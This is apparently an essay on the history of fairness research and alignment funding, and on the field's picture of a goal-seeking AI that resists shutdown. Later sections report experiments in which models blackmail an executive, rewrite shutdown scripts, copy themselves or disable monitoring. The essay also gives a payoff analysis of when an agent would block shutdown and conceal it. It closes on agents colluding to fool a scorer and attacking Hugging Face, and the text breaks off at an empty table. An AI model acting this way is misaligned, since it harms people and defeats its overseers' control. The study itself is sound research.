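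Both sides of the COMPAS dispute also had predecessors. Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, which is a rule about error rates. Robert Linn described equal precision that year, though he did not recommend it. By 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick had considered making both kinds of error rate equal across groups, a rule now known as equalised odds.

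None of these researchers had any contact with COMPAS, so the court case is a poor explanation for the formulas. Anyone who selects people with an imperfect test, and can later see who succeeded, can sort the results into the same four categories ProPublica used. American civil rights law gave people in both periods a reason to compare groups. The two periods are also directly connected, since Chouldechova notes that calibration was already an accepted standard in educational and psychological testing.

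The older work also shows that researchers had alternatives. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the older work relied much more on regression and correlation, which use the whole range of scores. From the late 1970s, test designers also checked whether people of equal ability but from different groups were equally likely to answer each question correctly. Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no equivalent in machine learning. The later field therefore reinvented only part of the earlier one, and its preference for yes-or-no decisions comes more from machine learning's usual tasks than from courts.

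Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness nearly stopped after 1976. Its leaders had concluded that each formula contained a value judgement that statistics could not settle. Machine learning researchers reached a similar conclusion about fairness in 2016, but their field kept growing. Shared data may be one reason. In the earlier research on tests, Cleary had to work out some students' race from class photographs, whereas machine learning researchers who disagree about what fairness means can still compare their methods on the COMPAS data.

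### From tables to language models

The three datasets are tables, with a row for each person and a column for the answer. Language models mostly produce text, and research on their biases drew on other material. By 2021, Fabris and colleagues had found separate fairness tests for machine translation, judging the mood of a text, working out whom a pronoun refers to, and text written by language models. Such a test might check whether a program links "she" to a nurse more readily than to a doctor, which requires no record of who was rearrested.

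This work also covers people whom the older tabular datasets leave out. None of the 36 tabular datasets that Simson and colleagues examined in 2024 recorded religion. Only three recorded disability, and no study in their survey used that information. Yet researchers had already studied prejudice against Muslims in language models, because religion comes up in text without needing its own column.

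The older measures have carried over more directly to models trained in advance and applied to new tables. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests such models on 120 tasks from recent census surveys, then adds the Adult and COMPAS datasets to check that the results hold beyond those tasks. It still measures fairness by differences between groups in selection rates and error rates.

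The conflict between those measures depends on how a model is used, not on its type. False positives don't apply when a language model writes a reference letter. But if an employer uses the same model to choose which applicants to interview, and the share of suitable applicants differs between groups, the employer must choose between the measures that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed over.

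## Who paid for alignment research, and whether the work followed the money

The COMPAS data became a standard test in fairness research although no sponsor had promoted it. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, began with donors but no shared data or tests. Its funding record is unusually open because Open Philanthropy, which became its largest funder, published its reasons for many grants. They show that the foundation arrived late, learned about the problem partly from people it might fund, and had strong doubts about the best-known research programme of the time.

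### From private gifts to large grants

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For more than a decade it relied mainly on donations from individuals, including the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In a 2016 assessment, Open Philanthropy described MIRI's early work as mostly publicising the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI turned to full-time mathematical research only in 2013, and its income in 2015 was still only $1.6 million.

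University researchers got their first large funding opportunity in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on AI risks (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025, *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*). The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with dangerous technologies, invited researchers to apply for the money. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute had $6 million for the first round and would have had to reject a number of promising proposals without more money, so Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million.

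Open Philanthropy got its money from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It was a leading funder in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which gifts do the most good. Its yearly spending on technical safety research rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017.

Most of the 2017 increase came from one grant. OpenAI, then a young non-profit, had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) instead proposed $10 million a year for three years in general support, along with a seat on OpenAI's board for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky. The foundation expected to gain more from this partnership than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, among other things. In the same month, Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General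 Support* (2017) announced just under $2 million for an Oxford institute that had studied threats to humanity since 2005.

The OpenAI grant was an attempt to influence a laboratory early, as the sponsor in Arthur's model does by paying before the outcome is settled. It is hard to tell what the grant achieved, because OpenAI had other large sources of money and would probably have carried on without it, and nobody can observe how a different board would have treated safety research.

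### Rivals, governments and companies

In 2022 Open Philanthropy briefly had a large rival, the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund made $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety between February and August. More than a third went to Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory in Berkeley. FTX collapsed that November, the grants stopped, and some recipients had to return money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Tallinn, lasted longer. It gave away $5.5 million in 2020, $42.3 million in 2023 and $34.9 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI.

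Governments became major sponsors in 2023, when Britain set up a £100 million taskforce that soon became its AI Safety Institute. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, later set aside £59 million for work on mathematical guarantees of safety. Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union started smaller programmes.

AI companies employ many alignment researchers but don't publish spending totals, and their promises are not a reliable guide. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it then had to a new "Superalignment" team, then disbanded the team ten months later. The sums that companies give to outsiders are better documented. A joint industry fund has awarded $9.2 million, mainly for tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund that the British institute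 runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own model-training service, so the grant influences a project's tools as well as its budget. Investors have also put about $268 million into start-ups that sell AI security or tools for understanding models.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The organization now runs funds that other donors can join. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a new non-profit that aims to automate alignment research with help from mathematical theory. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). $52 million of the grant depends on how well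 Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

| Funder | Years | Amount | What it favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private donors to MIRI | 2000–2015 | $1.6 million income in 2015 | Publicity, then mathematical theory |
| Future of Life Institute | from 2015 | $39 million | Open calls for proposals, at first mainly from academics |
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | 2015–2024 | about $305 million | Work close to current machine learning, with some theory |
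| The same | 2026 | $160 million to Resolution | Theory and automated research |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2020–2025 | $144 million | Many organisations and topics |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | $18.7 million in named grants | A wide mixture |
| British AI Safety (now Security) Institute | from 2023 | about $159 million, mostly budgeted | Testing of advanced models, with some grants for alignment |
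| ARIA | from 2024 | about $74 million budgeted | Mathematical guarantees |
| Canadian and Australian institutes | from 2024 | about $56 million budgeted over four to five years | Testing |
| AI companies' joint fund | 2024–2025 | $9.2 million | Tests for biological, cyber and agent risks |
| Venture investors | from 2023 | about $268 million | Security products and interpretability tools |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | over $130 million in preparation | Protection against AI's wider effects |

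These amounts cannot simply be added together. Some are payments and others are budgets, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another's programme.

### The money still to come

Much larger sums may come from the wealth of AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. It cites an estimate of $3.7 billion each, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion, or far more at Anthropic's later valuations. NDTV adds that employees have pledged shares worth billions and that the company is matching these pledges. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's forecast that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

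Only part of this would go to alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned the pledge while discussing concentrated wealth in an essay on the risks of AI. The essay also covers misaligned systems and misuse, but his examples of successful giving were programmes that had saved lives in poor countries. Donors may also delay their giving. In August, commentary in Fortune (2026) predicted that most of the newly rich would use donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but let the donor choose charities later.

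The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of OpenAI, has been more specific about its plans. Its March pledge covered health research and AI's effects on jobs and children's mental health, according to Fortune (2026). The foundation expects to spend more than $1 billion across its programmes within a year, and $25 billion over a longer period on curing diseases and what it calls AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI co-founder Zaremba divides the resilience work into four areas: biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but now considers alignment "only one part of the puzzle". For model safety, the foundation intends to support independent tests and industry standards as well as basic research.

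If Berger's forecast is right, most of the money for checking AI models will come from the companies whose models most need checking. Donors who hold shares in a company won't necessarily favour it. But the field's income would rise and fall with the value of those shares, and FTX's collapse shows how suddenly such money can disappear.

### Whether papers followed grants

A public dataset from July 2026 allows a rough comparison of money and research. Its compiler recorded 323 events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, including 79 grants worth about $764 million in all. The compiler also counted papers on 23 topics by searching titles and abstracts for key phrases, and calculated a ratio for each topic that had both grants and papers:

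ratio = papers on the topic / (grants for the topic × papers per dollar across the field)

A ratio of 1 means a topic has as many papers as its grants would predict. For interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, the ratio is about 37. The topic had 657 papers in 2025 alone, but only $1.04 million in grants over the whole period. At the other extreme, agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical research on idealised reasoning agents, had fewer papers than its grants would predict.

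The interpretability figure may not show that researchers chose the topic without direction from funders, because the dataset leaves out what companies spend on their own research, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have produced some of the best-known work on the topic. If the field's average stayed the same, another $37 million would bring the ratio down to 1. That would pay for about 50 researchers for one year at $750,000 each, including their computing.

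The dataset lists venture capital separately from grants, and including it almost removes the gap. Counting all venture capital as grants, including the $50 million that investors put into the interpretability start-up Goodfire, lowers the ratio for interpretability from 37 to roughly 1. Start-ups spend some of their money on products and sales, so this overstates what went into research. But if the companies' laboratories spent heavily on interpretability compared with other topics, the finding would reverse, and money would be ahead of papers.

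The result for agent foundations may also be misleading. The papers that MIRI chose to represent this programme in 2016 had titles such as "Inductive Coherence" and "Optimal Predictors", which a search for the programme's name could easily miss. From 2018 MIRI also kept much of its research private. Its grants may have produced little, or the search may have missed what they produced.

Other weaknesses affect the whole dataset. One person decided what to record and how to classify it, and recent years received much more attention than early ones. About a third of the $764 million is budgets that governments announced for whole programmes, which may differ from what they paid. The dataset contains $177 million in individual grants from Open Philanthropy, but the foundation's yearly totals add up to about $305 million. The larger figure agrees well with Taillandier and colleagues, who count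 more than $270 million between 2016 and 2023.

The timing of grants and papers is mixed evidence that the work followed the money. After removing duplicates, the compiler found 1,317 safety papers from 2022 and 2023, and 6,004 from the next two years. Papers increased more than fourfold while recorded grants rose by only about 40 per cent, from $242 million to $335 million. Grants had already risen about fourfold between 2020–2021 and 2022–2023, from roughly $59 million. The later growth in papers would fit a delayed response to that increase, except that much of the added money was probably the British taskforce's budget. ChatGPT also appeared in late 2022 and gave researchers a reason to enter the field whether or not they had a grant.

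Whether funding or research came first varied by topic. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.4 million in 2021, two years before the laboratory set out a full programme on AI control, which looks for ways to use models safely even if they have bad intentions. The funder had backed a group of people who then found a new problem, much as ARPA's early grantees did. Work on evaluations, which test what models can and will do, came before the grants. Specialist groups had started by 2022 and 2023, but the dataset lists no grants for the topic before 2024. The number of papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models towards answers that people prefer, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, after companies had adopted the method for their chatbots. The dataset lists no grants for that topic.

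Money probably had a stronger effect on who was able to enter the field. Taillandier and colleagues interviewed people in the movement and in related research, mostly between 2016 and 2021. One computer science professor thought that moving into AI safety would mean losing funding and supporting fewer students. A graduate student had chosen the subject for moral reasons, after thinking about the welfare of future people. Ordinary science agencies paid for little of this work at the time, so a private funder could make such a choice much easier.

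### How funders decide

For its larger early grants, Open Philanthropy had a staff member investigate the organisation, consult technical advisers and write up the case. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has several advisers rate applications separately, then uses a program to turn their ratings into suggested grants. Both involve more checking than the "handshake" Feigenbaum remembered from ARPA, but they still depend heavily on the judgement of a few people.

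A former head of an American AI policy group published a detailed criticism of these procedures in 2025. The critic had earlier helped run competitions for homelessness funding, in which applicants knew the scoring rules in advance. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and up to three for enrolling people in health insurance. The critic found no comparable rules for most grant applications in AI governance. Almost nobody on the grant-making teams of five major funders seemed to have made grants outside effective altruism. The critic also thought that these teams had many more people with research backgrounds than political ones, and therefore funded research when the field needed lobbyists.

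The critic's group had depended on the same funders, so this was not a neutral view. Its proposal suits work with countable results, such as building apartments, better than theoretical research, because nobody can measure how much a theorem has reduced the danger from a future machine. Written criteria would still have made it easier for outsiders to see a funder's preferences and argue with them.

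Several of the funders corrected factual errors in a draft of the criticism. Karnofsky had already defended relying on judgement more generally. In passages that Taillandier and colleagues quote, he argued in 2016 that no academic field had the relevant expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and that nobody clearly qualified as an expert. He also defended "hits-based" giving, in which a funder accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes. This is a reasonable answer for a new field, but it makes mistakes hard to detect, because a funder can always describe a failed grant as a bet worth making.

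Shared networks are easier to document. Dario Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review applications to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and was one of the advisers who assessed MIRI in 2016. He and Paul Christiano, another of the foundation's advisers, worked at OpenAI when it received its $30 million in 2017. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this on the page announcing the grant. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, whose shares may pay for much of the field's next round of giving.

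The funder, its advisers and its grantees had been talking to one another for years, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. These relationships don't prove that a grant was a mistake, because in a field this small, the people who understood an application often knew the applicant.

### A funder with doubts about the founding agenda

The assessment of MIRI shows how independent a funder could be of its field. Karnofsky had declined to recommend MIRI in 2011, when he worked at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Open Philanthropy later made AI risk one of its main causes and credits early conversations with MIRI as one reason. So MIRI had helped shape Open Philanthropy's view of the problem well before receiving any of its money.

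In 2016 MIRI submitted five recent results to Open Philanthropy, four of them on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. Four Open Philanthropy advisers reviewed the papers, as did seven professors and a graduate student, and each finished paper had at least one outside reader. One staff member spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda, and the foundation and its advisers then met for a day.

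Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although one paper received high praise. The foundation compared the combined output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers agreed strongly that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. That doubt now looks justified, because deep learning has since become the basis of all the leading AI systems.

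MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would be unimpressed unless they had much more time for discussion. The choice of reviewers somewhat supports its complaint. All four advisers had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with two colleagues, which set out a different programme based on machine learning. They had good reason to think their own approach more promising, but they were also judging a rival programme. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest and had worked with MIRI, tended to be the most favourable.

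Open Philanthropy could have justified any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 for one year, partly because of the signal a larger grant would send. The foundation wanted more researchers and a wider range of approaches in the field. It thought its own assessment might be wrong, and that MIRI deserved credit for explaining early on how an AI system's goals could go wrong. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. MIRI called the grant its largest to date and planned to double its research team again, with help from other donors (MIRI, 2016).

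The foundation had warned that it would probably end its support within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case. Instead, the next year it increased its support to $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", which was still unpublished in 2016. Most of its advisers remained sceptical, but the foundation now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2,652,500 over two years, this time on the advice of a committee set up to support effective altruist groups.

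The funder therefore resisted the founding agenda without trying to end it. In 2017 it paid OpenAI eight times as much per year as it paid MIRI, and it gave most of its money to other approaches. But its grants also supported theoretical work that its own advisers doubted, the opposite of what one would expect if funders simply made a field copy their preferences. MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024 mainly because it had come to think that research would not succeed in time.

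### Government sponsors and the turn to testing

Governments account for about 44 per cent of the grants in the 2026 dataset, nearly all made since 2023. They have been especially important for evaluations. The dataset lists about $97 million for evaluations, almost all from 2024 and 2025, and governments provided nearly four-fifths of it.

The $97 million figure depends on how the compiler classified new institutes. More than half of it comes from counting the entire announced budgets of the Canadian and Australian institutes, which also do other work. The British institute also tests models, but most of its much larger budget is counted as field-building. Counting that money as evaluations would more than double the total. Under either classification, governments put far more money into testing than private donors had.

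In February 2025 the British institute changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute also dropped "Safety" from its name that year. In April 2026 the British institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete a 32-step simulated network attack.

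A test like this has much the same appeal as counting wrong words in a transcript. The model either gets through the network or it doesn't, and the institute can repeat the test with every new model. But the test mainly measures what somebody could do with a model, not whether the model does what people intend. A model that helps its user rob a bank is a security problem even though it obeys its user. A weak model with bad intentions might look safe because it would fail to complete the attack.

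The British government kept supporting alignment research after its institute was renamed. Five months later, in July 2025, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund that grew to about £30 million with help from OpenAI and others. Members of the institute's alignment team then helped found Resolution, so private money now pays for work that began under a government sponsor.

It is too early to call the emphasis on security an imprint, because the governments are still paying and still want these tests. The AI companies' joint fund and the OpenAI Foundation also chose cyber and biological risks, and OpenAI had a pressing reason of its own after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It brought in Redwood to help investigate. Stan reports that Redwood is running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The imprint would be clearer if researchers with no interest in national security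 used the governments' tests because everyone else had published scores on them, as Microsoft did with Switchboard.

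## Alignment's first picture of the problem: one powerful agent with the wrong goal

Alignment researchers had a definite picture of their problem years before they had large grants or capable models to test. They imagined developers building a single machine more capable than themselves and giving it a goal that differed from what they really wanted. The machine would pursue that goal and resist attempts to switch it off. Researchers reached this picture by argument, because no such machine existed. They have since tested parts of it on language models, usually in invented scenarios, and in July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents provided an unplanned test.

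### The founding texts

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. Many prominent researchers say they joined the field partly because of his writing, which includes essays on machines that improve themselves and Harry Potter fan fiction. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example of a powerful agent with the wrong goal, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would turn everything it could reach into more of them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a much wider public.

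Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, gave the most compact early version of this picture in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. These include tendencies to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, avoid being harmed and acquire resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, applies the idea to a robot that only wants to win at chess. If its designers are careless, the robot will resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

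*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divided the picture into two claims. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence alone will not make a machine kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals will have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on.

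### Why a chess robot would resist

The argument about shutdown needs five premises:

1. The system chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal.
2. It understands that somebody may switch it off, and what would follow.
3. It expects less progress towards its goal if it is off.
4. It has some way of preventing the shutdown.
5. Preventing it costs less, by the system's own standards, than the shutdown would.

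Suppose an agent will earn 10 units towards its goal if it keeps running and 0 if somebody switches it off. If blocking the shutdown means giving up c units, the agent ends up with 10 − c by blocking and 0 by giving in. It therefore blocks the shutdown whenever c is below 10, and has no preference when c is exactly 10. If the chance of a shutdown were only 30 per cent, it would block when c was below 3. The calculation doesn't assume that the agent fears death, and it is the same whether the units are chess games or cured patients.

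Developers can change the payoffs. In the next table, blocking costs the agent 2 units.

| Arrangement | Agent allows shutdown | Agent blocks shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0 | 8 |
| Penalty of 12 for blocking | 0 | −4 |
| Penalty of 12, but developers notice only half the time | 0 | 2 |
| Payment of 10 to the agent if it is switched off | 10 | 8 |

A penalty for blocking shutdown works if the agent is sure that its developers will notice. If they often miss what it does, the agent still blocks the shutdown and also has a reason to hide what it did. Concern about deception therefore follows from much the same reasoning as concern about shutdown.

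The payment in the last row is a simple version of an idea from the field's mathematical period. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026), a review of the argument and the experiments it inspired, describes work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, and by Nate Soares and colleagues, on agents that are indifferent to interruption. The payment must be exactly 10 units to make the agent indifferent. An agent that received 11 units for being switched off would give up as much as 1 unit to make it happen, and one that received exactly 10 would still have no reason to repair a broken off switch.

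The argument that the agent will try to acquire resources is similar. If a second computer would raise its earnings from 10 to 14, it will give up as much as 4 units to get that computer. Omohundro adds that the agent has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts while getting resources.

The third premise can be doubted. If the chess robot's goal is for games to be won, no matter who wins them, replacing it with an equally good robot doesn't set back that goal. An early objection held that highly intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics, which would make capable systems less dangerous than Omohundro feared. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, someone has to build ethics into a system. The self-preservation argument also shows only that a system has a reason to stay on, which its other goals may outweigh.

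### What faded

In his lecture, Omohundro also claimed that a machine able to rewrite itself would end up behaving like the rational agent of economics, which gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. This claim mattered a great deal to the field's early mathematics. He argued that such a machine would want to remove faults like circular preferences. Somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, for example, could drive in circles forever, spending money on every trip and never ending up better off. The machine would also protect its utilities from change, since a book-loving agent reprogrammed to burn books would work against everything it valued before.

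MIRI reasoned that if all advanced machines were going to resemble this ideal agent, it made sense to study it before anyone built one. This led to MIRI's work on agent foundations, which included decision theory and corrigibility (a system's tendency to accept correction).

Language models turned out to fit this picture poorly. Developers train them on text and then on human judgements and tasks, and nobody can inspect one and find a list of utilities. In the public dataset described earlier, foundational and strategic work falls from 67 per cent of the field's events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026. The first figure rests on nine events, so the size of the fall means little, but agent foundations has almost no entries after 2021 apart from MIRI's turn to communication and policy in 2024.

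The worry about shutdown survived because it applies even to systems that fall far short of an ideal agent. The system only has to pursue a task fairly consistently and recognize that a shutdown would end the task. Researchers dropped most of the mathematics and kept the question of what such a system would do when somebody tried to stop it.

### From the chess robot to the office

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several companies. In the best-known experiment, as Chin describes it, the researchers gave each model an ordinary business task at a fictional company and access to the company's email. The model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down later that day. The researchers watched to see whether it would use the affair to blackmail the executive.

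Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models tested were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die. Telling the models not to blackmail anyone reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

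The design follows Omohundro's argument closely:

| What the argument requires | What the experiment provided |
|---|---|
| A goal | A business task in the model's instructions |
| Knowledge of the shutdown | An email about the executive's plan |
| A way to prevent it | Another email, about the affair |
| No cheaper way to reach the goal | A scenario with the harmless options removed |

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. The results therefore show that many models will do something harmful to achieve their goal when a scenario sets up all the conditions for it. They give little evidence of how often those conditions would arise in a real office, and Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use.

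Two other groups ran related tests, which Chin summarises. Palisade Research, a non-profit, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. Claude and Gemini models nearly always complied. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find out that a different model would replace it. o1 tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of runs and, in a related test, tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 per cent.

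Simple versions of the argument have trouble explaining the differences between models. Claude and Gemini models also had maths problems left to solve, so an unfinished task cannot by itself explain what o3 did. Palisade suggests that training on maths and coding may reward models for getting round obstacles. Under Omohundro's definition, a drive appears only if nobody counteracts it. But that makes the claim hard to refute, since a defender can attribute every obedient model to good training.

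### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Chin considers the evidence stronger because three organisations reached similar results with different methods. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are less convinced. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

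Early attempts to teach apes language produced striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found from the videos that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a jumble of requests for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions and no clear account of what would count as evidence.

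Some of the tests contain something like a trainer's prompt. In one that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, the instructions told the model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and that nothing else mattered. A model that then disables its monitoring may be doing what it was told. A control condition partly supports this objection. According to Chin, when Apollo removed the strong wording, o1's attempts to disable its monitoring fell from about 5 per cent to under 1 per cent, but did not stop altogether.

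Summerfield and colleagues think scheming is possible in theory, which is why they want better experiments. They also distinguish being able to scheme from being inclined to. According to Chin, Apollo presented its o1 results as evidence only of ability.

### Did the stories supply the behaviour?

A model learns from text that includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. It might therefore resort to blackmail because an AI in such a story would, rather than because it has reasoned that blackmail serves its goal. If so, researchers who expected dangerous machines found them partly because earlier writers had expected them too.

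Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues found some support for this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), a study of Anthropic's models. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, with hardly any examples of the model using tools on its own. They think that in the office scenario the model fell back on what it had learned before safety training, most likely from science fiction, and treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Goals alone can't easily explain this, because changing the name doesn't change what the model has to gain.

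Training on a mixture of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and fiction about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate series of experiments, the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests started at 22 per cent. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave in scenarios similar to the tests lowered it only to 15 per cent. Examples in which the model also explained its values lowered it to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well.

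The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Advice to users seems unlikely to remove a tendency that any goal-seeking system is bound to have, so the original behaviour was probably shallower than the word "drive" suggests. A perfect score can also mislead, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on scenarios resembling the test, yet misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

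Researchers still look for failures of this kind. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put newer models into simulated workplaces and found that some secretly altered code or mislabelled records. In one case the model objected to the research it had been asked to do, and its own survival was not at stake. The reasons for disobedience are therefore more varied than in 2008, but the usual test still follows a single AI agent among people.

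### A small community

Critics instead point to the field's culture to explain why the founding picture lasted. One study describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, drawn together by effective altruism, concern for the far future and fear of human extinction. The community brings in newcomers and spreads its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions.

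Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that a young researcher can train, find money and publish without leaving the community. Much of the discussion takes place on LessWrong, a web forum, and on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where newcomers have to earn "significant trust" from existing members, even if they work on alignment professionally. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, says one reason researchers outside universities give for avoiding the usual conferences is that everybody they want to talk to already works with them.

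Some of this is justified. For years most academics regarded the subject as fringe, and one researcher compared their reaction to people's suspicion of a religious recruiter. Even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper, and overworked reviewers increasingly leave the reviewing to ChatGPT. But a community that formed because outsiders would not listen can easily stop considering their views. Forums and training programmes also become more useful as more people join, and Arthur expected early choices to last under that condition.

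The founding picture's omissions are clearest in the field's uneasy relationship with AI ethics, whose researchers concentrate on harms that are already well documented. The COMPAS score may have done exactly what its maker intended, and if so, the dispute over its treatment of Black defendants hardly counts as an alignment problem under this picture. A founding text about courts or employers would probably have started with who chooses the goal and who is harmed by mistakes.

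It is harder to show that funders' philosophy caused this narrowness. Yudkowsky and Omohundro had set out the problem before the large donors arrived, and the largest of those donors doubted MIRI's mathematics from the beginning. The field's methods have also changed almost completely. More plausibly, donors helped preserve the question by supporting people who already thought loss of control was the main danger. Applications to MATS, a well-known training programme for alignment researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, bringing in many outsiders. If newcomers with other backgrounds still choose to study shutdown and deception, the community's culture will seem a weaker explanation for the field's focus.

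### Hugging Face

Many alignment researchers would reply that the picture lasted because AI systems began to behave as it predicted. The break-in at Hugging Face is a better test of this than the office experiments, because nobody designed it to provoke misbehaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. Two staff from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and one researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

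In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test. Each had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to complete in this way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. About 1,200 agents, most of them copies of an unreleased OpenAI research model, eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

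Within hours they had worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they wrongly concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed by handing in the flags. Instead they spent days trying to fool the imaginary scorer, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, largely hoping to find out how the scorer worked.

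METR used an AI model to classify the reasons for joining the attack that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
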